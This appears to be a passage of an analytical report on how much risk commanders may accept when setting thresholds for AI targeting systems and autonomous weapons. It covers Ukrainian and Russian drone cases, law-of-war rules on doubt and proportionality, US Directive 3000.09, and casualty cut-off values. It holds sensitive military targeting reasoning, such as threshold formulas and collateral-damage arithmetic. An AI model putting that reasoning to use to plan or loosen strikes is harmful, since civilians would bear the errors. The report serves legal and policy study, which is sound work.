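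Still, ISAF's experience shows that a commander can sometimes do the work earlier and so reduce errors without delaying the attack. Before our commander's guns support the infantry in the city, her staff could map the clinics and learn when the market is busy. When a mortar then opens fire, they would need less checking to reach the same certainty. A setting that changes only the number of checks during the attack cannot provide this benefit.

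### How long an approval stays valid

The information behind an approval also becomes outdated. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a congressional advisory body, addressed this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 report. It argued that an autonomous weapon left for a long time in a fast-changing environment such as a city may need more frequent human authorisation than an equivalent weapon under water or in space. At set points, the weapon would pause until a person had reviewed its status and authorised its next actions.

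The commission did not put numbers on this, but a simple model shows how much the surroundings matter. Suppose that each hour there is a 5 percent chance that civilians will move into an area that was empty when the commander approved the weapon. After six hours, the chance that they have moved in is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. To keep that chance below 10 percent, she has to check the area again about every two hours. At sea, where the hourly chance might be 0.1 percent, she could wait more than four days between checks.

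The commission rejected a rule that a person must approve every step. It argued that once someone has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the remaining steps can run automatically and that person is still accountable. How many steps should be automated depends on how uncertain the system's behaviour is, how serious the threat is and how much time there is. The commission also warned that a blanket rule could drive commanders to use less precise, unguided weapons, which might cause more collateral damage.

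That last argument is strongest when an unguided shell is the real alternative. If the alternative is a guided weapon with a human operator, or no strike at all, the rule's drawbacks may be much smaller. Renewed authorisation also requires a working radio link and an up-to-date view of the area. A commander whose drone loses contact as soon as it crosses the front cannot renew the authorisation, so she has to limit the drone's flight in advance.

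### Drones near the front in Ukraine

Jamming has made this a practical problem in Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains that in the most common use of AI, a human operator picks the target and machine vision locks on to it for the final stage of the attack. The operator then sees the surroundings just before the machine takes over. As late as the winter of 2026, an article in The Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) stated that there was no evidence of any country using an AI weapon without a human in the loop.

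Later reports describe weapons with looser limits. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a Ukrainian test in 2024 in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns the company that made the drones. In AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he says that there was no video feed or connection to the drones, and that the company has not repeated the trial. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article in a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reports that human operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck. The article describes Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence for these deaths, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones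 Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) also treats the claim as unconfirmed.

If the account is right, the operators relied almost entirely on limiting where the drones attacked. Yahoo's *Ukraine's AI drones entered 'Terminator mode' and killed Russian soldiers* reports that the ten drones first flew three to five kilometres towards the front for about ten minutes. That distance would have kept most Ukrainian troops out of danger, and a small quadcopter's battery limits how long it can search for targets. But there was no limit on the type of target, so the safety of the test depended on the operators being right that only the enemy was there. A drone that attacks everything it sees would also attack a medic, a villager who stayed behind, a Ukrainian scout or a Russian with his hands up.

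The Russian drones that attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had narrower limits. According to Ukrainian officers and the experts who examined the wreckage, operators programmed one drone to fly to that station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). It navigated using pictures of the terrain stored on board. It hit a wall on its approach and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. A specialist at CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

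The evidence comes largely from one side in the war. The investigators found no antennas for communicating with an operator, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that they also read unencrypted code listing the kinds of objects the system had learned to attack. Reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, but Meduza notes that the original article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

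Nothing in this account suggests that the drone misidentified anything. Propane tanks are easy to recognise, and the drone's limits on location and target type were quite specific. The three people died because someone sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in an inhabited city and the drone failed to fly round a building, so a higher threshold would not have helped them. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps, as well as at recruitment centres, so the limits served to find the target rather than to protect anyone near it.

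Ukraine's own practice is harder to establish. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages, although the country has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Yet according to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, with no reported deaths. The Straits Times opinion article *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) describes Hornet drones attacking supply routes around Mariupol in June without human intervention. Tests may be exempt from the rules, or the rules may allow more than their wording suggests. None of these accounts gives a time limit for an approval or a number of civilians that would stop an attack.

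Supply routes also can't be assumed to be free of civilians. At a medical facility near Pokrovsk in 2025, 70 percent of injuries among soldiers and civilians came from attacks along highways by FPV drones, which a pilot usually steers by video, according to figures cited by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. The figure does not separate the two groups, but both were evidently using the same roads. A limit such as "vehicles on this highway" would cover an ambulance or a family leaving the area as well as an army truck.

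Fedorov wants robots and drones to do the fighting wherever possible to save soldiers' lives (NV, *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*). If they do, the danger that delay poses to troops becomes a weaker reason to accept more risk. When only a drone is at the front, a commander who waits may lose only the drone or the target, unless the target is about to attack people elsewhere.

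### The factors together

The table shows how each factor should change the chance of a wrong strike that a commander accepts, all else being equal. Several factors usually apply at once, and they may conflict.

| Factor | Direction | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians near the target | Accept less | A mistake may kill them, and so may a correct strike |
| Clutter and hiding places | Check more, especially where people may be present | Identifications are less reliable, even if the area has no civilians |
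| Friendly troops near the target | Accept less, and always check positions | A mistake may kill them, but a position check can be quick |
| Friendly troops about to be overrun | Accept more, but keep quick checks where forces are mixed | Delay costs lives, though the danger does not improve the identification |
| Serious threat from the target itself | Accept more if the threat is real and close | Sparing a real target would do more harm |
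| Plenty of time before the target can do harm | Accept less | More checks cost little, provided their results reach the person deciding |
| Long time since anyone looked at the area | Renew the authorisation, sooner in a city than at sea | People may have moved in since the approval |
| Target is a person | Accept less | Appearance may not reveal whether the person is fighting, surrendering or a bystander |
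| Target is a recognisable military machine | Accept somewhat more | Its shape is good evidence of what it is, but not of whose it is or who is nearby |

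## What limits do law and higher orders place on the commander?

A commander can adjust the risk she accepts to suit the surroundings and the mission, but only within limits set by others. The law of war applies even in an emergency, and her superiors can add stricter orders. Most of the legal limits are expressed in words such as "doubt" and "excessive" rather than numbers. Someone has to interpret these words before software can apply them, and lawyers disagree about how to interpret them.

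### The duties in every attack

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to it but accepts that the rules on distinction and proportionality bind it as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and regard as obligatory.

Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from lawful targets. Article 48 requires armed forces to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature, but a house meets it only if the enemy uses it or intends to. A classifier's score for "tank" is evidence about the first condition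 only. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, point out that people often neglect the second condition, and give the example of a remote bridge whose loss might not hinder the enemy.

Whether an attacker may target a person depends on that person's status. Members of the enemy's armed forces may be targeted, but under Article 51(3) civilians may be targeted only "for such time" as they take a direct part in hostilities. The status of insurgent group members is disputed. Schmitt and Schauss, like many states, think an attacker may target any member, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes only members with a continuous combat role. A group's cook would be a lawful target under the first view but usually not under the second. Even 99 percent certainty that a man is the cook does not settle whether he may be targeted, so someone has to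 choose between the two views before engineers define the software's target categories.

When a person's status is in doubt, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as schools and houses.

Article 57 requires precautions from those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

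The last duty is proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The drafters chose the phrase "expected to cause" over "create a risk", and Schmitt and Schauss think this wording requires more certainty that the harm will occur. According to the ICRC's commentary, "concrete and direct" excludes advantages that are hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term. Some delegates objected that the rule compares things with no common unit. This is still true, because armies have methods for estimating civilian deaths before a strike but no comparable figure for military advantage.

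The rules on doubt and proportionality cover different deaths. If our commander mistakes a van for a tank, the main legal questions are whether there was too much doubt and whether she took feasible precautions. If she correctly hits a tank and the blast kills three civilians nearby, the question is whether those deaths were excessive. The threshold formula adds both kinds of death together, but a lawful strike has to satisfy each rule separately. Proportionality also weighs civilian deaths against military advantage rather than against lives saved, so three deaths may be excessive if the tank is broken down and abandoned, but lawful if it is leading an attack.

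### How much doubt is too much?

Schmitt and Schauss reject a literal reading of "in case of doubt", which would rule out an attack whenever there was any doubt. They reason that states have always attacked some targets without being certain of them. But the negotiators of the 1970s never agreed how much doubt should rule out an attack. They rejected an Australian amendment that would have presumed that a person was a civilian until "his status is otherwise established". They also rejected a proposal by Belgium and Britain to keep the presumption until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act.

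States have since adopted their own interpretations. Under the British manual, a person is presumed to be a civilian only in cases of "substantial doubt", and this presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect her troops or preserve the military situation. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine includes a presumption of civilian status for objects but not for people.

In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual, which now instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The earlier version denied that this presumption was part of customary law, a position Schmitt and Schauss considered a mistake. It did require commanders to decide in good faith on the available information, and it prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". The revision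 brings the United States closer to its allies, though the manual still gives no percentage for how certain a commander must be.

Legal scholars have tried to be more specific. Schmitt and Schauss describe two rival proposals before giving their own.

Adil Haque argues that an attacker must always at least reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target. This requires evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence against it and is reliable enough to justify any belief. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises as the danger of sparing the person falls. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they seem about to attack a much larger number of people, a reasonable belief is enough. If they threaten about three people, the soldier must be reasonably confident that the men are lawful targets, and if they pose no immediate threat, reasonably convinced.

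Geoffrey Corn borrows standards from American law on police searches, in which a more intrusive search requires stronger evidence. A commander would need only the equivalent of "reasonable suspicion" to attack military equipment and personnel, especially in a battle against a conventional army. Attacking objects that normally have a civilian use would require "probable cause", and attacking civilians who seem to be taking part in the fighting would require a "preponderance" of evidence, meaning that the conclusion is more likely than not. For unconventional targets away from active fighting, Corn suggests "clear and convincing" proof.

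Schmitt and Schauss argue that the required certainty varies with the stakes, so an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. They think this fits existing law better, because proportionality already weighs civilian harm against military advantage case by case. They also cite the ICRC's own guidance, under which the standard of doubt depends on the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to the attacking forces or to protected people. They accept that some minimum certainty is required, since nobody seems to defend attacks based on speculation, but they do not say what that minimum is.

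### Would the law allow a threshold of 0.33?

The calculation of expected deaths gave a threshold of 0.33 for striking when enemy tanks are about to overrun the commander's troops. A wrong strike would kill five civilians in a van, and each tank she spared would kill ten soldiers. A vehicle with a true 0.40 probability of being a tank would exceed that threshold, although it is more likely to be a van.

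Schmitt and Schauss express their view as a formula. An attack is justified when

V_DE × P_DE > V_UH × P_UH

V_DE is the value of the desired effect and P_DE is the probability of achieving it. V_UH is the value placed on the unintended harm to civilians and P_UH is the probability of causing it.

They express the probability of the desired effect as the product of three numbers: the probability that the identification is correct, the probability that the attack destroys the target, and the degree to which destroying it would bring about the desired effect. The probability of unintended harm is the probability that the object is protected multiplied by the probability that the attack destroys it.

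In the simplest case, the shell is equally likely to destroy a tank or a van, and destroying a real tank always saves the ten soldiers. The formula then reduces to p > F / (F + M), as in the cost calculation, but here F is the civilian harm and M is the value of the effect. The threshold is 0.33, and the attack on our vehicle would be justified.

More realistic numbers raise the threshold. A shell that lands close to a van will probably kill the people inside, but a tank's armour may protect it. If the shell always destroys a van but destroys a tank only half the time, the threshold rises to 0.50. If destroying the tank also achieves only half the desired effect, because another takes its place, the threshold is 0.67. An attack on a vehicle with a 0.40 probability of being a tank then fails the test. A staff that used the simple formula could therefore fire at vehicles that it should not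 attack under Schmitt and Schauss's full version.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, because nobody can put an exact number on the value of an attack. The formula also gives an alarming result when the stakes are very high. Suppose a car driving towards a camp contains either a bomb that would kill 100 soldiers or five civilians. The formula would allow the commander to fire if the probability of a bomb were above 5/105, or a little under 0.05. Firing at twenty such cars, each with a 5 percent chance of containing a bomb, would on average save 100 soldiers and kill 95 civilians. Only the ban on speculation could prevent this, and Schmitt and Schauss leave open how much certainty it requires.

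Haque's minimum would rule out an attack on the vehicle at 0.40, however many soldiers were in danger, because the evidence cannot clearly outweigh the alternative when the vehicle is probably a van. Haque wrote about attacks on people, but the same reasoning should apply here because the van has passengers.

Corn's standards are harder to apply. Attacking a tank requires only reasonable suspicion, which does not require a probability above one half, so 0.40 might be enough. Attacking a van, which is normally a civilian object, would require probable cause. The choice of standard therefore depends on what the vehicle is, which the commander is still trying to decide. The surroundings could help, since almost any vehicle in a column advancing under fire is likely to be military, but the 0.40 should already include that evidence.

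Under British policy, a 60 percent chance that a vehicle is civilian looks like substantial doubt, but the commander could reply that she was protecting her troops. American rules of engagement have often been stricter than the law. In Afghanistan and Iraq, US forces needed "positive identification", defined as "reasonable certainty" that the target was legitimate. For counter-terrorism strikes away from active battlefields, a 2013 White House policy required "near certainty" about the target and the same certainty that no non-combatants would be hurt. A 40 percent chance that the vehicle is military would meet neither standard.

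Schmitt and Schauss dislike the term "positive identification" because it suggests a fixed threshold, whereas they think the law depends on context. Their objection makes sense for a person deciding about one target. For example, a soldier at a gate with two seconds to decide about a speeding car may reasonably fire without believing the car is probably a bomb.

A threshold in software, by contrast, applies to every object the system meets until someone changes it. If the commander sets it at 0.33 because tanks are about to overrun her troops, the same setting would apply an hour later to a lone vehicle driving away. Yet Schmitt and Schauss say that an attack on forces retreating in disarray is usually worth less than one on forces that are fighting. Their view might justify a particular attack at 0.40, but it is an argument against a single low threshold for a whole mission. The choice of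 threshold also depends on a guess about how many soldiers each tank would kill, and a frightened staff will tend to guess high. When people set a threshold in advance and apply it to many objects, a minimum somewhere above one half is the more defensible reading of a presumption of civilian status.

The duty of precaution limits the use of low thresholds under every view. If a quick look or a position check is feasible, Article 57 requires it. The commander can use a threshold of 0.33 only when there is no time to check, which is also the only case in which the cost calculation supports it.

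### What a reasonable commander does with a score

The law judges an attacker by what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time, not by the outcome. A commander who hits a civilian bus after careful checks has therefore not necessarily broken the law. One expert manual on air and missile warfare defines the relevant level of doubt as one that would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back.

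A commander's belief must be reasonable as well as honest. Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that commanders must make reasonable assessments based on the information they have "or reasonably should have". For a commander who relies on a confidence score, this includes knowing roughly what the score means. A score of 0.95 that developers tuned for the battlefield can mean a 28 percent chance that the target is real in the city, where real targets are rarer. A commander would find it hard to call her belief reasonable if she did not know this but her staff could easily have told her.

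The commander does not have to understand the classifier's mathematics, but she needs to know whether its developers tested it in conditions like today's, how often its recent identifications were right, and which civilian objects it tends to confuse with targets. She has time to find this out before the mission, whereas an officer with ten seconds for each target does not. The most important test of reasonableness may therefore apply when she chooses the setting, well before any particular strike.

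Trumbull illustrates this with an imaginary drone that searches for armoured vehicles and dives into them. In tests, it recognises 99 percent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it came across 30 school buses in a morning, it would attack about three of them, yet a commander who heard only the 99 percent figure might think the drone very safe.

The commander can reduce the risk to civilians without abandoning the drone or waiting for a better classifier. Trumbull suggests using it at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are probably parked. In a town, she could also choose a smaller warhead to protect people near a correctly identified vehicle. Together, these measures could make the classifier's errors far less likely to kill anyone, even though its error rate would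 stay the same.

In the example, night flying helps because testers had discovered the problem with school buses. It would not protect an ambulance if the drone also confused ambulances with armoured vehicles and nobody had tested for that. The suggested measures address only known errors, so a reasonable commander would want to know which objects the testers left out.

The legal test also applies to each attack separately. Suppose a threshold leads to 1,000 strikes, each with a 3 percent chance of hitting a wrong object. Each strike might be reasonable on its own, yet the commander can expect about 30 of them to hit wrong objects. The articles on distinction and doubt do not limit that total, so any limit has to come from orders.

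### When must someone verify the target?

A person using a decision-support system can verify each target before the strike. An autonomous weapon may find its target hours after launch, when nobody is watching. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, also selects its own targets, but it fires at missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. Selecting targets is much harder for a drone that attacks vehicles on land, where civilians are more likely to be present.

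Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asks when the duty of verification in Article 57(2)(a)(i) applies to such weapons. In military doctrine, selecting a target means gradually narrowing a pool of candidates. The operator usually chooses a category, such as enemy tanks in a certain area, and the weapon then finds a particular vehicle that matches. According to Sari, the duty concerns that particular vehicle, so nobody can complete the verification at launch.

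Sari divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and picking out the individual object. For the drone, the commander could do part of this in advance. She can decide that enemy tanks are military objectives and study the test results to judge how reliable the software is. But only the drone's sensors and software will gather information about the particular vehicle and pick it out.

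If this is right, the threshold on an autonomous weapon is part of verification. It sets how much evidence is enough to attack an object that the commander will never see. According to the drones' maker, neither a person nor the software verified the individual targets in the 2024 Ukrainian test.

The ICRC suggests that the operator must complete verification before launch, and maintains that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. Together with Sari's argument, this would make it very difficult to lawfully use a weapon that finds its own targets, because the particular target is unknown at launch. A commander might still use one lawfully in a small area where she had already identified every vehicle. Trumbull agrees that legal duties belong to people, but thinks a commander can meet them by limiting when and where the weapon operates, so that she can be confident about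 whatever it hits.

The disagreement also affects proportionality. That rule concerns harm from attacks on military objectives, so, as Sari notes, people have to verify the target before they can assess whether the harm would be excessive. Trumbull imagines a weapon that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours. If it finds a tank in a field during a battle, there may be no civilians nearby, but if the tank is driving through a town, there may be many. One assessment before launch cannot cover both cases unless the commander excludes the town from the search area or assumes the worst case for civilian harm there.

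Trumbull's position is the most practical of these, but it depends on small areas and short flights. As the area or flight time grows, the commander knows less about what the weapon will encounter, so her confidence at launch is a less reliable guide to the vehicle it eventually attacks.

### Who may set the level in the United States?

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. It dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last published a major revision in January 2023. The directive sets conditions for developing and using these weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

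The central condition in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is still that every weapon the directive covers must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Weapons must also complete their attacks within a time frame, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do this must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing.

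If the commander intends an attack within the next 30 minutes on a two-kilometre stretch of road, the directive does not allow a drone to go on searching after 30 minutes or follow a truck into the next village. If the enemy has jammed the radio link, the drone cannot ask the operator whether to continue, so it has to stop. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a search of 100 square miles for a day can comply as easily as one who intends a search of a single field.

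Senior officials review autonomous weapons before commanders can use them. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development starts, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops receive it. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, but no autonomous weapon meant to attack people. The main exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles.

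A weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings come to differ substantially from those the officials approved. Combatant commanders, the senior officers in charge of US forces in a region, must use weapons consistently with their design and testing. If officials had approved an autonomous weapon for tank battles in the open, our commander could not send it into a city without another review.

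The directive does not mention an adjustable risk setting. The sensible way to apply it to one would be to test and approve the weapon across a range of settings and let the commander choose within that range. The under secretary for research and engineering already oversees the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, though the directive gives no figures. A national minimum of this kind, which each commander could make stricter, would fit the way rules of engagement work.

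Operators must also be able to see easily which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. A display that showed this might have helped the Patriot headquarters officer who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 without realising that they would fire.

The directive excludes systems that are "not weapon systems", so software that only recommends targets to a headquarters seems to fall outside it. The controller that Lowrance and colleagues designed would then need no senior review as long as a person gave the final authorisation. A commander could reduce the earlier human checks to a minimum, and the directive's safeguards on time, area and stopping would not apply.

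In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official described the policy more strongly, saying the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require a human in the loop in the usual sense of a person who approves each attack, since it also sets rules for weapons that attack without such approval. The official also said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use.

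### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. In late July, Tan still treated the update as forthcoming. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide to the rules.

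The memorandum gives the direction of the revision but not its wording. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for reliable and controllable systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. A commander who could halt a drone only after its first wrong strike might meet that definition. The memorandum states that commanders remain responsible and accountable, but it does not contain the phrase "human judgment".

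It also removes one possible limit on commanders by requiring contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which US forces depend. The issue had come up a few months earlier, when the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

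Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps combat veteran, objected to the speed of the revision. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might then withdraw American access to their bases. An enemy who knew that such deaths could lose the United States its bases would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians. Gallego's argument gives the Pentagon a military reason for caution in addition to the legal one.

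Congress may write some of the limits into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and make the existing review process mandatory. Humans would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or stop them, and the weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon, and Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

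If those records included the threshold and the score for each attack, investigators could find out whether a wrong strike came from a permissive risk setting or from a classifier that gave a high score to the wrong target. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds the office that the bill puts in charge of testing.

### Guidance for the officer who launches the weapon

Directive 3000.09 covers developing weapons in much more detail than using them. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), published by the US Army War College, proposes filling this gap with rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

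Certification means training people specifically to plan attacks with autonomous weapons and recording that training as a formal qualification. One organisation, such as the Army's artillery school, would be in charge of the subject. Hawley's account of the Patriot crews is a good argument for certification, if the training includes cases where the system is wrong.

Deveraux argues that a lawful planning process by a certified staff is enough to count as appropriate human judgement. The commander could then release an autonomous weapon much as she releases other destructive munitions. Deveraux warns against reserving this decision for unnecessarily senior officers. A general far from the front may take too long to answer and may know less about the ground than the officer requesting permission. However, local commanders under attack will feel the most pressure to accept risk.

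The restrictions would include some general limits on targets and situations, but most would depend on the mission. Deveraux would rather have planners consider these limits through a checklist for each mission than impose sweeping bans that would make the weapons hard to use. The checklist could include the risk setting, the area, the duration and the conditions in which developers tested the software. It would help careful planners, but others could rush through it without changing the plan.

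For accountability, the military would investigate unintended attacks and share the lessons through a database, as it does for aviation accidents. The database would give future commanders evidence of how often each setting had led to mistakes, but only if units reported near misses as well as deaths and someone examined what the weapons had hit.

The framework is based on the idea that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux is right that these earlier decisions matter and that the debate often overlooks them. But by this standard, people are in control of both a drone that attacks everything in a city and one that requests approval before each shot, so the standard cannot help anyone choose between them.

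Deveraux and Sari also disagree about obligations after launch. Deveraux holds that good planning can satisfy the requirement for human judgement, while Sari holds that the duty to verify continues until the weapon has identified a particular target. American policy could adopt Deveraux's view of "appropriate" judgement without settling the legal question, because complying with the directive does not by itself satisfy the law of war.

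Deveraux describes three kinds of mission to show that the military already lets machines kill without direct supervision. These are hunting important targets, stopping incoming missiles, and denying ground to the enemy, for which armies have long used mines. The missile case is persuasive because there is little time and few civilians are in the way. Mines are a weaker precedent because they detonate without any check on who the victim is, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply to them.

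### The talks in Geneva

A group of government experts has discussed common rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for about a decade, under a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Governments disagree on whether such rules should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have opposed a binding treaty.

The experts will have to agree on which weapons the rules cover. A June 2026 draft, quoted by Sari, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator. Suppose an operator orders a drone to hunt tanks in a valley, and the drone finds and attacks one. The rules cover the drone if "select" means only choosing the particular tank. But if the word also includes the operator's choice of tanks as a category, a government could argue that the drone did not select its target alone and is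 therefore not covered.

Sari suggests looking instead at how the operator and the system divide the work. This would also be more useful for assessing a risk setting, because changing the threshold or the number of human checks can alter that division without changing the weapon.

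## How are limits on civilian deaths set, and what happened when they were raised?

Civilians often live near lawful targets, and the law of war requires the commander to judge whether the expected harm to them would be excessive. Some armed forces attach a number to this judgement. Their staff forecast the civilian deaths from a strike in a collateral damage estimate, and if the forecast is above a set number, called the casualty cut-off value, the commander needs approval from someone more senior. Unlike the 0-to-100 knob that Lowrance and colleagues propose, this value is measured in a unit anyone can understand, civilian deaths, and armies have used it in real wars.

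### How staff forecast civilian deaths

Staff use the target's position and a proposed weapon to work out which buildings the blast and fragments would reach, then estimate how many people are inside each one. US forces have used a table of likely population densities for this estimate, and a program nicknamed "Bugsplat" that uses imagery and other data to forecast harm.

Suppose our commander wants to bomb a house in the city where the enemy stores mortar shells. Five civilians live next door, where the bomb would kill 80 percent of the people inside. Another 20 live a little further away, where it would kill 10 percent. The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.1 = 6. If her cut-off is five, she has to ask a higher headquarters for approval. A smaller bomb might kill half the people next door and nobody further away. That would lower the estimate to 2.5, so she could approve the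 strike herself.

The cut-off therefore gives her a reason to choose the smaller bomb. It also gives hurried staff a reason to assume that only three people live next door, because that assumption lowers the estimate for the larger bomb to 4.4.

A cut-off value can be as low as zero, so that any expected civilian death needs senior approval. It was reportedly 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the later campaign against Islamic State, it varied with the type of target and how built-up the area was. The United States formally added these values to its method in 2011 but had dropped them from doctrine by 2018, reportedly because they did not work well.

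The value determines who must approve a strike, but not whether the strike is lawful, because that also depends on the military advantage of hitting the particular target.

Strict limits can delay strikes and cause forces to miss targets. David Deptula, a retired general who helped run the air war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules had made US forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. In 2015, planners told Deptula that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because for some targets they had to be completely certain that no civilian would be harmed.

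A permissive rule does not require anyone to strike, however. Houston Cantwell, another retired general, was flying an F-16 over an Afghan town in 2010 when the convoy below came under fire from four directions. The rules allowed Cantwell and a second pilot to bomb the buildings in self-defence. They held back because the bombs would have destroyed the neighbouring houses too, and because the enemy's fire did not seem to be hitting anyone. The pilots could not have learned from an estimate of expected deaths that the convoy could wait. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

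### What the estimate leaves out

The most obvious gap is people nobody knows about. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that 50 people are sheltering in the cellar of a targeted house, and that the bomb would kill them all. The expected number of deaths is five, the same as for a strike that is certain to kill five people. Staff who know about the possible shelter can include it in their estimate, but staff who rely on a standard density table may count only the usual number of residents.

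Software may help find civilians and protected places near a target. The No Strike List of protected places can be out of date, so Palantir proposes also checking phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers. Its tool can also flag civilians who are only passing through, and a user confirms or rejects each detection. Phone data would still miss families whose phones are dead after a week without electricity.

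Estimates often leave out secondary explosions too, which matter a lot in our example because the house is full of mortar shells. They also tend to omit later effects. If a strike cuts the power to a water pumping station, people may fall ill weeks later in a district the blast never reached. A count of deaths excludes the injured and people left homeless, although the legal rule also covers injury and damage to civilian objects.

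The method also depends on the staff identifying the target correctly. If they mistake a family's house for a command post, they count the people inside as enemy fighters, and their estimate of civilian deaths may be zero. A casualty limit would therefore have done little to prevent the roughly half of Afghan casualties in CNA's analysis that resulted from misidentification.

Finally, a cut-off applies to each strike separately. With a cut-off of five expected civilian deaths, a commander could approve 100 strikes expected to kill four civilians each, or 400 in total, without needing anyone else's approval.

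### Does the number replace the judgement?

The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey thinks numbers like these have begun to displace the judgement that the law requires. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), she describes the cut-off value as part of a longer trend of turning legal and ethical questions into thresholds and statistical models. The trend goes back at least to Vietnam, where US forces scored villages on how much control the government had over them, using data that were partly subjective and sometimes manipulated. AI could strengthen the trend by producing numbers faster than people can question them. Dorsey adds that armies underestimate this effect because they see decision-support systems as mere tools whose errors a person will correct.

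A limit on expected civilian deaths can influence a decision even when everyone knows that it is not a legal test. If the limit is 15, a strike expected to kill four civilians looks modest, and the officer may approve it quickly. If the limit is zero, the same strike goes to a general, who asks whether the target is worth it.

Commanders also have to weigh consequences other than deaths and military advantage. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes British practice, in which a legal adviser deals with whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser with whether they should. A lawful strike on a commander in a crowded district might still turn local people against the force or split a coalition, and the estimate does not include those consequences.

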